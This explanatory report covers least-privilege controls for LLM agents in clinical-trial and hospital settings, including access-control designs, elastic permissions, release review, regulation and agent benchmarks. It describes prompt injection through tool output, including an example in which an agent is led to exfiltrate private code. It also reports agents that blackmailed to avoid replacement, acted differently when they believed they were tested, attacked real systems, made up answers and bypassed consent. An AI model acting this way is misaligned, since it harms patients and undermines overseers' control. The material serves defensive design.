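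*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program regardless of who runs it. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. During a task, it records each transfer of information between users, agents, tools and databases as a link in a graph. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks whether the path leading to it in the graph matches a forbidden pattern.

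One of SEAgent's sample rules blocks a sensitive write after the agent has taken in unfiltered text from outside. Another blocks email after the agent has read sensitive personal data. Rules like these can stop a harmful sequence even when each call would be acceptable on its own. They also address the confused deputy problem. In one demonstration, an untrusted web browsing agent asks a trusted smart lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocks the request because it began with the untrusted agent.

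In Progent's example, SEAgent's first rule would probably block both the forwarded inbox and the Slack summary that the user wanted, since the agent produces both after reading outside email. If an administrator labelled the whiteboard as unfiltered, the rule might also stop the configuration agent from writing any display rule. Rules about arguments suit that agent better. SEAgent's approach is more useful for an agent that handles both patient data and outgoing messages.

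SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, a default that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. Its sample rules would not stop an agent from mistakenly copying a record from a local patient database into a chat channel, because the rule about personal data covers only the email tool. Ji and colleagues present the rules as a baseline for others to extend, and they assume that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them to. The tool choice experiments contradict that assumption.

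Progent and SEAgent both have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. ASB is another attack benchmark, and API-Bank contains ordinary tasks.

| Design and benchmark | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, ASB | Successful attacks | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| SEAgent, AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 39.1% | 0% |
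| SEAgent, API-Bank, one tool | Correct tool calls | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| SEAgent, API-Bank, two tools | Correct tool calls | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| SEAgent, API-Bank, three or more tools | Correct tool calls | 63.4% | 67.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained the agents' usefulness on both of its benchmarks. SEAgent's 0% attack success rate is harder to interpret, because Ji and colleagues measured attacks on AgentDojo but ordinary performance on other benchmarks. A system that refused every call would also score 0%, and these figures don't show how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks SEAgent would have stopped. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory component switched on, the average share of correct calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. The policy check took only a few thousandths of a second.

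### Objections to policy checks

A hospital may have dozens of agents, and somebody has to write their rules. Narrow jobs take less work, since the configuration agent's policy has only four permissions and the same template works for the next form. For broader jobs, a model can draft the rules, as in Progent, or label the tools for a person to correct, as Ji and colleagues did. The drafts will contain mistakes, as both models' choices did in Noyan's experiment. A maximum that the data's owner sets limits the harm from rules that are too broad, but doesn't help with rules that are too narrow.

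Narrow rules cause false refusals. SEAgent wrongly refused two API-Bank tasks, or 5.13% of those with three or more tools. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment, which could easily happen in a clinic. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these refusals but also reopen a route for injected instructions, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. It might be better to let the agent record only values that came from the patient's own file.

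A refusal could also lead an agent to try another route, as agents did after temporary errors in Yang and colleagues' scenarios. Those errors did not involve permissions, so the comparison is imperfect, but the possibility is a good reason to put every tool behind the same check. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to report false refusals, the burden on users and delays, as well as the share of attacks blocked.

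The usual alternative to refusing an action is to ask a person to approve it. The workload seems manageable for Progent, since only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo required approval. However, people who approve nearly everything may not notice a request they should refuse. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure showing that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, though many of those requests were presumably reasonable.

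A more worrying objection is that an attacker might influence the rules themselves. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may obtain broader permissions than the user intended. Progent's first policy is fairly safe if the user wrote the request, but if a trial designer pastes in a sponsor's email, a malicious sentence in it would help determine the policy. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes an audit whose first phase runs once per task and uses only the trusted objective and a fixed catalogue of tools. This keeps out text that the agent reads later, but not text that the user has already pasted into the objective. The configuration agent can avoid the problem if the designer selects the study and form from menus and software copies those two values into the template. The free text still affects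 what the agent writes, but it can't change which study or form the agent may write to.

Agents that work through a screen are the hardest to limit from outside the model. The same mouse click might save a draft on one page and delete a study on another, so clicks don't fit Shi and colleagues' assumption that everything an agent does passes through tool calls with clear names and arguments. The organisation can instead give the agent its own user account with few rights in the application, and a browser that can open only that application. These limits are coarser, because the application may be able to restrict an account to one study but not to one form. If the agent needs only a few actions, building a tool for each is probably worth the effort.

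### Permissions that expand on demand

Partway through a task, an agent may need something its policy doesn't allow. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues propose letting it borrow extra permissions for a limited time and at a price. The agent starts with a small baseline of free permissions, and its owner sets an envelope of permissions it may borrow. A ceiling forbids certain actions and combinations at any price, including access to both untrusted text and sensitive data together with a way to send data out or change something.

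The price depends on how powerful the borrowed permissions are and how close the session is to the ceiling. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. Before any surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

cost = total weight of borrowed permissions × 1 / (1 − p)

where p is the fraction of a forbidden combination already present in the session. With one of the three elements present, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and with two it is 3. The credential service refuses any request that would add the third. The agent pays from a budget that refills slowly, and the service withdraws everything borrowed when the budget reaches zero. Each loan also has a time limit, which is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

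In their worked example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. A coding agent that has read untrusted public comments has to repair a failing build. Read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Read and write access together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute, with the higher multiplier applied because writing to a public repository adds a second element. The agent reads for six minutes, then requests write access, at a slightly higher rate because of its earlier request. It finishes the repair six minutes later and returns both permissions, having used 93 units in total. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

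Later, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository per minute, and each request uses more of its budget than the last. When it tries to publish, the ceiling blocks it. It doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth repository, so the service sends the owner a single request covering that one and any later ones. The owner sees that an agent meant to summarise comments is seeking access to 22 private repositories. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to the eight it had.

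The budget puts a firm limit on how much access the agent can hold and for how long. An agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour unless the owner adds more. Reading a private repository uses at least 3 units per minute in this session, so the agent could hold at most 900 / (3 × 60) = 5 repositories for the whole hour. But copying a file takes seconds, and in the example the agent held each private repository for at least 11 minutes. Only the ceiling prevented it from publishing the code. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the budget limits exposure, not harm, and recommend forbidding permissions whose misuse cannot be undone, or requiring approval for each use. For patient records, a limit on the number of records opened would be more useful than a limit on minutes.

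The worked example is a simulation with parameters that the authors chose, and they present the design as a proposal for research. The design partly relies on agents choosing cheaper options when they can see the prices. The labelling experiment gives limited support for this, since labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. However, the experiment did not test labels together with an enforced budget.

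An organisation can adopt the baseline, envelope and ceiling without the prices. The configuration agent could start with the pregnancy-test policy. If it needed field names from the company's shared form library, software could grant read access for ten minutes. If it needed to change a second form in the same study, the designer would have to confirm the request. The ceiling would block access to patient records and the live system, even if the designer approved it.

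## Moving the agent's work into the live system

The configuration agent stays out of the live system, but the rule it writes goes there once somebody releases it. A wrong rule then reaches every hospital in the trial at once. Access limits can't catch such an error, so the release procedure has to catch it.

A release can also include code with more access than the agent that wrote it, which is worse than a mistake. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) separates configuration, which uses functions a system already has, from customisation, which adds new code. This distinction matters more when an agent does the work. A display rule in the platform's own rule language can only show or hide a form, but a script runs with the live system's permissions, so it might read patient records that the agent itself could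 never open. Limiting the agent to configuration therefore leaves reviewers with much less to inspect.

### From draft to rollback

A study configuration goes through six steps:

1. The agent drafts the rules in UAT. The team saves them with a version number, the designer's original sentences and the name of the model that translated them.
2. Someone who knows the trial compares each rule with the protocol.
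3. Testers run scripts in UAT. Each script gives the software version, the starting conditions, the steps and the expected result.
4. A named person at the organisation responsible for the system reads the test results and the list of known faults, then approves the release.
5. A deployment service copies the approved build to the live system.
6. If the build turns out to be faulty, the team restores the previous version and follows up the participants it affected.

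The comparison in step 2 has to start from the protocol, because the designer's sentence may already be wrong. For example, a protocol might require pregnancy tests for "women of childbearing potential", and the designer might write this as an age range. The agent could translate the designer's sentence correctly and still leave out a woman of 52 who can become pregnant. EMA expects the team to specify the configuration in advance and verify that it is consistent with the protocol. It also expects each requirement to be linked to the test or other activity that covers it, which makes untested requirements easy to find.

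The build that goes live has to be the one people approved. If the agent can edit the rules after step 4, the approval means little. The team can compute a hash of the build at approval and have the deployment service refuse any build with a different hash. Reviewers should also see every difference from the previous release, including changes nobody asked the agent to make.

Changes during a trial are harder to schedule. If a protocol amendment raises the age limit for pregnancy tests, EMA wants the team to decide whether the change applies to all participants or only some. A site can receive the change only after getting the necessary approvals, unless the change removes an immediate danger to participants. Sites may get their approvals at different times, so the live system may temporarily have to run two versions of the rule. Investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each site,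 also need to know what changed on a form and when.

Restoring an earlier version may take minutes, but it doesn't make up for tests that were missed while the wrong rule was live, such as a pregnancy test due in week 4. The team therefore needs a way to list everyone who had a visit during that period and should have seen the form. Under EU law, the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) has seven days to report a serious breach, which might include a run of missed safety tests. The team should also rehearse the rollback in UAT using records testers entered under the new version, because restoring old rules could hide answers that staff have already given.

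### One instruction with 27 readings

Take the instruction "show the pregnancy test form to women aged 18 to 50". It looks complete, but it leaves at least three things open:

- "To 50" could include the whole year in which a woman is 50, stop on her 50th birthday, or stop the day before.
- Her age could be her age at enrolment, at the visit, or on the day someone opens the form.
- If her birth date is missing, the software could hide the form, show it, or make staff enter the date first.

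These choices combine into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different rules, and more if "women" could refer to either recorded sex or gender. Some choices are easy to make by accident. If the platform stores age as a decimal, the condition "age ≤ 50" excludes a woman of 50 years and three months. In many databases, a comparison with a blank value doesn't count as true, so a missing birth date would hide the form without any warning.

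The most harmful readings are those that hide the form from someone who needs it, because staff then do no test and may give the study drug to a pregnant woman. Showing the form unnecessarily usually leads to an unneeded test and some lost time. The team might therefore decide to show it when the recorded sex is female and the participant's age in completed years at the visit is 18 to 50 inclusive. If the sex or birth date is missing, the platform shows the form and prompts staff to enter the missing value.

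The test cases below distinguish that rule from the others. Each invented participant enrols on 1 March 2027 and has a visit on 1 September 2027.

| Participant | Age | Correct result | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman born 1 June 2009 | 17 at enrolment, 18 at the visit | Show | Using age at enrolment |
| Woman born 2 September 2009 | Turns 18 the day after the visit | Hide | Rounding age to the nearest year |
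| Woman born 1 June 1977 | 50 years and 3 months at the visit | Show | Stopping on or before the 50th birthday |
| Woman born 5 September 1976 | 50 at the visit, 51 when staff open the form a week later | Show | Using the day someone opens the form |
| Woman born 1 June 1976 | 51 at the visit | Hide | Including women of 51 |
| Woman with no birth date | Unknown | Show, and ask for the date | Treating a blank as "no" |
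| Man born 1 June 1990 | 37 at the visit | Hide | Ignoring sex |

All 26 wrong combinations fail at least one of these cases. A tester who tried only a woman of 30 and a woman of 70 would get the right answer from all 27 rules. The EMA asks for similar cases when software calculates doses, with test data at the boundary between one dose and the next.

Testing can still miss a problem in the live system. For example, if some live sites record only the year of birth to protect privacy, the platform can't determine whether a woman born in 1976 is 50 or 51 at a visit in 2027. EMA requires the team to document any difference between the test and live configurations and assess whether it matters.

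Someone who works from the protocol and hasn't seen the agent's rule should fill in the "correct result" column. EMA recommends that, where possible, the tester should not be the author of the test case. This helps catch flaws that authors overlook in their own scripts, but it doesn't correct wrong expected results. If the designer believes that "to 50" stops at the 50th birthday and writes both the instruction and the script, an independent tester will follow the script and record a pass. The same problem occurs when an agent writes the tests for its own rules.

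### How many errors get through

Some invented numbers show how much this independence is worth. Suppose a study has 200 rules and the agent gets 3% of them wrong.

| Stage | Wrong rules left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's draft | 200 × 0.03 = 6 | 99.8% |
| After a reviewer who catches 80% | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 70% |
| After an independent test that catches 70% of the rest | 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 | 30% |
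| After a test script based on the same misreading instead | 1.2 | 70% |

Even with both checks working, about three studies in ten would go live with at least one wrong rule. A company that released 40 such studies would have about 14 wrong rules in use. Most of these might concern trivial fields, but the calculation is no reason to expect that.

The test author probably shares the misreading behind some real errors but not others. If that is true of half of the 1.2 remaining errors, the test misses those 0.6 and catches 70% of the other 0.6. That leaves 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78 errors, more than twice the 0.36 that a fully independent test would leave.

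The reviewer's 80% catch rate is the figure an organisation is least likely to know. Because 97% of the rules are right, a reviewer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 97% of the time, so a record of sensible approvals is weak evidence that the reviewer catches errors. The team can measure the catch rate by adding rules it knows are wrong to the review queue in UAT and removing them before release. If the reviewer catches 16 of 20, the best estimate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

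### Review under load

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A heavy workload makes careful checking harder. Software teams provide some recent evidence because they review a lot of AI-written work and keep records of it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI.

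The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Meanwhile, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

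Those percentages understate the change because the total volume had tripled. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds (0.21 × 3.1 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.7), while the number without one roughly quadrupled (0.79 × 3.1 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 4).

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers followed AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features. They warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would be even less reassuring in a trial, because engineers usually undo a change when something has visibly broken, and staff would see nothing wrong if a form failed to appear.

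Among changes of similar size from the same month, AI-written pull requests at the company were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The extra load seems to have weakened the review of all changes, not just AI-written ones.

On GitHub, where many projects depend on volunteers, review is less consistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI-generated pull requests there get no review, and that AI agents write most of the reviews that do happen. People often take part by steering the agent instead of assessing its work independently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI closed without an explicit review. Pull requests from people with little responsibility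 for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A hospital would want the opposite, because newcomers are less likely to spot an agent's mistake themselves.

The evidence on effort is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds. None of these studies measured how many planted errors reviewers caught, so they can't supply a catch rate for the arithmetic above. But they make it risky to assume that a catch rate measured in a quiet month will hold when the agent doubles the number of builds. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, the errors left after both checks would rise from 0.36 to 0.9.

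### Deciding what people should read

In January 2026, experts from universities, health systems, regulators and companies discussed the use of AI in late-stage research in general at a Duke Clinical Research Institute think tank meeting. According to the institute's *AI in Clinical Development*, they concluded that human oversight remains necessary but that reviewing every AI output is not feasible at scale. An AI system might, for example, screen thousands of health records or process a continuous stream of data from wearable sensors.

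A study configuration is much smaller. At five minutes each, 200 rules take nearly 17 hours. That is tedious but possible, and a trial that will run for years probably has time for it. The think tank's conclusion applies better to a company that releases several builds a week.

Its participants proposed sorting AI uses by risk, with light checks for drafting and summarising, focused validation for work that informs how a trial runs, and rigorous validation for anything that directly affects trial endpoints or decisions about patients. The same idea can guide the review of a single build. Suppose 40 of the 200 rules concern safety, dosing or eligibility. The reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each of those and two and a half minutes on each of the other 160, which also comes to 1,000 minutes. The rules have to be sorted by what happens if they are wrong, because the riskiest ones can look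 very simple. A person should do the sorting, or fixed software that goes by the form's name, because an agent sorting its own rules could misread a safety form and assign it the shorter review.

Another proposal was to send people the outputs the AI is uncertain about. The phrasing problem that CTTI described suggests a way to find such outputs from the configuration agent. The platform could ask the agent to translate several rewordings of the same instruction, run the resulting rules on the same invented participants, and flag any disagreement. For example, "women aged 18 to 50" and "women from 18 up to 50" might well produce different rules. This check would miss a mistake that the agent makes in every version, because the results would agree.

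The participants also suggested supervisory agents, which check other agents' work and call a person when quality drops. They acknowledged that these could make the system more complex and fragile and would themselves need research. In pharmaphorum's *Agentic AI and the human element*, a Lindus Health engineer says an agent could detect a mismatch between a protocol that requires daily reports from participants and a platform that sends weekly reminders. Such an agent could be a useful extra check, but it may share the first agent's misreadings, especially if both use the same model. The article includes no measurements, and the engineer still wants people to give the final sign-off.

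### What regulators require, and of whom

The basic standard for running clinical trials is good clinical practice (GCP), published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) as guideline E6. ICH adopted the third revision, E6(R3), in January 2025. It took effect in the EU in July 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it as guidance that September. Under the revision, which is addressed to sponsors and investigators, validation should cover a trial's own configuration as well as the standard software, with effort in proportion to the risk. Validation here means documented evidence that a system consistently does what its requirements specify.

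EMA's guideline, in effect since September 2023, is more detailed, though it still cites the second revision. It also covers service providers, but the sponsor remains responsible. If a company like Lindus Health builds the configuration, the sponsor may rely on that company's validation documents only after assessing them, and must be able to show them to inspectors. EMA also has its own least-privilege rule, rejects shared accounts, and wants machine accounts to be easily distinguished from human ones. An agent therefore shouldn't work under a designer's login.

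EMA left AI-specific requirements to a possible future annex, so for now an AI tool has to meet its general requirements. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting list a GCP annex on computerised systems among the AI guidance in preparation, with a mature draft expected in late 2026.

In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. The regulation has been in force since 1997 and applies to records that other FDA rules require, including those of many trials. It requires validated systems, access limited to authorised people, and timestamped audit trails. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual, so an agent cannot sign off a release itself, and a person who lets an agent use their signature breaks the rule.

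FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* often comes up in discussions of AI validation, but it is guidance for medical device manufacturers and doesn't cover trial configuration. FDA issued the current version in February 2026, replacing one from September 2025. It recommends matching the amount of testing to the risk. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software* explains that, under the earlier version, a manufacturer might use scripted tests where the risk is high and let testers explore freely where it is low, but FDA doesn't prescribe a method for either. A trial team can use the same approach but can't cite the guidance as permission.

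The other is Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which is still a draft and addresses companies that make medicines. It covers AI models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input, and excludes generative AI such as language models, as IFPMA (2026), an industry federation, notes. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the draft indicated that manufacturers should not use generative AI in critical applications, but the 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing it. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to ask experts what safeguards might make this use acceptable, and whether some critical decisions should be excluded regardless of safeguards. At the June meeting, EMA expected to publish the annex in early 2027.

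### Does validation fit agents?

Participants at the CTTI meeting widely agreed that traditional computer system validation does not fit AI tools that work from prompts and produce varying outputs. A tester normally runs a script once and treats a pass as evidence that the software will behave the same way next time. A single pass is much weaker evidence for an agent, because it may translate an instruction correctly once and differently the next time. Regulators at the meeting also asked how existing frameworks could accommodate such systems.

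Some specialists think the existing rules are flexible enough. The Duke participants believed that FDA guidance already supports validation in proportion to risk, and blamed delays partly on organisations that test low-risk tools as thoroughly as high-risk ones. *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, makes a similar case for manufacturing and points out that a practice is not prohibited just because regulators haven't addressed it. The firm advises companies on these rules, and the article advertises its webinar. In January 2026, EMA and FDA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development, including a risk-based approach and management over a system's whole life. The principles are not binding, as Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* explains.

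Even if the amount of testing is flexible, manufacturers still have to decide what to test. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) identifies requirements in draft Annex 22 that language models struggle to meet. For example, a manufacturer has to prove that the test data are independent of the training data, which is difficult when only the developer knows what data the model was trained on. The model may also invent explanations for its answers afterwards.

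Testing the configuration agent's output is simpler than validating the model. The agent writes a fixed rule, and once the rule is in the build, conventional software applies it the same way every time. The seven test cases work equally well whether a person or an agent wrote the rule, and the team already checks human designers' work without validating the designers themselves. This approach would not work for an agent that made decisions in the live system, because there would be no finished rule to test before each decision.

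Checking the output may not catch errors caused by changes to the agent. A vendor can update the model overnight, and a reviewer who is used to one kind of mistake may miss a new kind. EMA already warns about suppliers that release new versions at short notice, and says nobody should use new functions until the responsible organisation has validated them or assessed the supplier's evidence. The team can apply this to the agent by fixing the model version and requiring approval for any change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

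Before approving the change, the team can run the new version on a stored set of instructions whose correct rules are already known. This resembles continuous integration, which runs a set of tests automatically after every change and which CTTI recommends adding to validation. The set needs to be large enough to reveal infrequent errors. An agent that gets 3% of rules wrong has a 54% chance of translating 20 instructions without an error, but only about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of translating 100 without one.

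## Giving an agent access to read live patient records

The configuration agent never needs a patient's record, but some clinical jobs require reading one. An agent can't use invented data to summarise the record of a patient a doctor will see at 10 a.m. To prepare a repeat prescription, it needs to know what the patient takes now and what last week's blood test showed. A month-old copy of the database would still list a drug that a hospital doctor stopped on Tuesday.

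Other jobs seem to need live access, but the model itself can do without it.

| Task | What has to read live records | Narrowest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Build a form | Nothing | The agent sees configuration metadata |
| Count patients overdue for a kidney test | A database query | The agent writes the query using dummy data, and other software runs it |
| Hold back renewals when the last potassium result is too old | A fixed rule | Ordinary software, with no model |
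| Summarise today's patient | The model | That patient's notes and results, for one session |
| Prepare a repeat prescription | The model, for part of the job | That patient's medicines, allergies and relevant results |

Whoever decides on access should first establish that neither a query nor a fixed rule could perform the task. If the model does have to read the record, the hospital can weigh the measured benefit against the worst outcome listed in its inventory of permissions. The hospital needs a written justification anyway to satisfy HIPAA's minimum necessary standard.

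### Advice to avoid sensitive tasks

Government security agencies advise against giving agents this kind of access. In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their reasons are that agents can behave unexpectedly, that an attacker who hijacks an agent gains all its permissions, and that methods for testing agents are still immature. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive process is needed before automating it.

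Taken literally, this guidance would keep agents out of patients' charts, since health records are sensitive. But the agencies also recommend short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, and human approval before an agent deletes critical records. That advice would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks, so the agencies presumably expect some to use agents for riskier ones. The guidance isn't binding, so a hospital can reasonably treat it as the default and record its reasons for departing from it.

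Health systems argue that the benefit is large and that they can contain the risk. Records have grown so long that doctors struggle to read them, and tired doctors also miss things. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues found that staff at Duke Health in North Carolina completed record-searching tasks 37.6% faster with Scout, an AI tool. Scout links each claim to its source in the chart, and a clinician decides what to do with the answer.

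The agencies illustrate the dangers with invented scenarios and give no rates, while Duke measured time, workload and quality but not resistance to attack. So neither source shows how often an agent that reads charts would leak one. The amount of access also matters a great deal. An agent that reads one chart, for a doctor who already has it open, departs only slightly from the agencies' advice, but they warn against giving an agent standing access to every chart in the hospital, however useful it may be.

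### What a pass in a test environment shows

The best-known test of agents on medical records is *MedAgentBench* (2025), a simulated record system with realistic profiles of 100 patients and more than 700,000 records. Its 300 tasks fall into ten categories, which include looking up results and placing orders. Two internal-medicine physicians wrote the tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026). In the original results, 12 models completed between 4.0% and 69.67% of the tasks, and the paper concluded that models were not yet ready to be highly reliable agents.

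Scores have risen a lot since then. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Cura 1T*, report 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.0% for a model from their own company, Actava AI. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so first and second place differ by one task. Actava kept the test questions out of training, but it used benchmark results to find its model's weaknesses, generate training data aimed at them, and decide which versions to keep. The model would therefore probably do worse in an unfamiliar hospital than its score suggests.

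A high score on MedAgentBench also reflects a narrow range of work. According to *PhysicianBench* (2026), a harder test in a similar record system, all 300 MedAgentBench tasks come from ten templates. On a revised version of MedAgentBench, GPT-4.1's score rose from 91% to 98% when it could keep instructions added after each failure. This memory may help mostly because the tasks are so similar. On PhysicianBench, where scores are much lower, one agent planned an urgent referral but never created it.

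*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six agents on 75 tasks in nine categories, from reading CT scans to auditing databases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest (57.3%), followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (50.7% each). Claude Opus 5 scored lowest (32.0%).

For a hospital that wants an agent to read records, the results by category are more useful than the totals. Opus 5.5 passed all six tasks that asked clinical questions about a record database, but only four of the eight audits, which required finding the errors researchers had planted in hundreds of thousands of rows. The perfect score on the clinical questions is weaker evidence than it looks, since an agent that succeeds only 61% of the time would pass six tasks in a row about once in 20 attempts.

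One of those six tasks combined 51 questions that the agents also answered in smaller batches. Opus 5 got 48 right in batches but only 27 when it received them all at once. It left 24 of the calculations undone and filled in the most common answers from the training examples. A clinician who received that list would have seen 51 plausible answers with no sign of which ones the agent had made up. Opus 5.5 got all 51 right both ways, so this weakness may be fading, but a hospital should still test an agent on tasks as large as those it will handle in live use.

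It should also test the kind of reasoning the job requires. In *ART* (2026), two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered all 200 simple look-up questions correctly. They scored 28% and 64% when they had to combine values from a 24-hour period, and 32% and 38% on questions about thresholds. Current models would surely do better. But a renewal often depends on a threshold, such as whether potassium is too high, and a test made up of look-ups wouldn't reveal a problem with threshold questions.

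A single success doesn't show that an agent will succeed again. *CHI-Bench* (2026) covers longer administrative work, such as authorising treatment for insurance, under a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best agent completed 28.0% of tasks on a single attempt. When agents attempted each task three times, none completed more than 20% of the tasks every time. Some agents also moved a case forward without valid consent, and a test that checks only for completion would count that as a success.

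A model's score does not automatically carry over to a hospital's installation of it. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) treats performance as the joint result of the model and the software around it, which supplies evidence, tools, checks and authorisation. Least privilege changes that software, so an agent that scored 94% with free access to a simulated record might do worse when it can read only medicines, allergies and blood tests. The hospital therefore has to repeat the test with the permissions it intends to grant.

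Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a concern listed by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 played an email agent at a fictional company and learned that an executive was planning to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The scenario was contrived, and a model's stated beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour. A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked real systems after deciding that they were simulated.

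A hospital's test environment is easy to recognise because its patients have names like "Test Patient 7" and their blood results may all carry the same date. More realistic records would help, but even then a good test result can't establish how the agent will behave with live records.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent works on live cases alongside the staff, but nobody acts on its output. A clinic that wants help with repeat prescriptions would send each request to both a clinician and the agent. The agent's drafts go into a separate store, and the clinician decides without seeing them. A reviewer later compares the drafts with the clinician's decisions.

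Because the cases are real, they give the agent little reason to suspect a test. To avoid giving it other reasons, the agent should have the same instructions, tools and permissions it will have later, and its prompt should not mention a trial. A stand-in replaces any tool that sends or changes something, returns a normal reply and records what the agent tried to do.

A high rate of agreement between the agent and clinicians can be misleading, as it can with human reviewers. If clinicians refuse 40 of 1,000 requests, an agent that approved everything would agree with them 96% of the time. The reviewer should concentrate on the 40 refusals. If the agent flagged 36 of them, its catch rate is 90%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. The reviewer should also check the requests that the agent flagged and the clinician approved, because the clinician may have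 been wrong.

Seeing 300 drafts without a serious error does not rule out an error rate of nearly 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance of producing such a run (0.99^300). At a clinic with 2,000 requests a month, a 1% rate would mean about 20 serious errors a month.

Shadow running requires live access, so the risk to privacy begins on the first day, before anyone benefits. Limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data have to be in place by then. The clinic also has to decide in advance what happens if the agent detects a danger that staff missed, such as a high potassium result. A clinician who isn't handling the requests could check such warnings the same day and act on the real ones. That would spoil the comparison for a few cases, but leaving a patient in danger to protect an experiment would be indefensible.

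Shadow running also can't show how staff will use the drafts, since they never see them. A clinician who would have spotted an overdue blood test without help may overlook it after reading in a tidy draft that everything is in order. The clinic can measure that only with a small pilot. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expanding an agent's access and independence in phases, and reducing both after failures. For the clinic, that could mean a month of shadow running, then drafts for two clinicians, then drafts for everyone.

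### Scopes for one repeat prescription

Many hospital record systems share data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that divides a record into types such as medication requests, allergies and observations. SMART on FHIR, which is based on OAuth, lets an app request access to some of these types. The permissions it requests, called scopes, can be quite narrow.

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, asks for more. The agent needs the patient's age, current medicines, allergies, diagnoses, recent blood pressure, and blood tests for potassium and kidney function. In the current version of the standard, it could request these scopes:

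```
launch/patient
patient/Patient.r
patient/MedicationRequest.rs
patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs
patient/Condition.rs
patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
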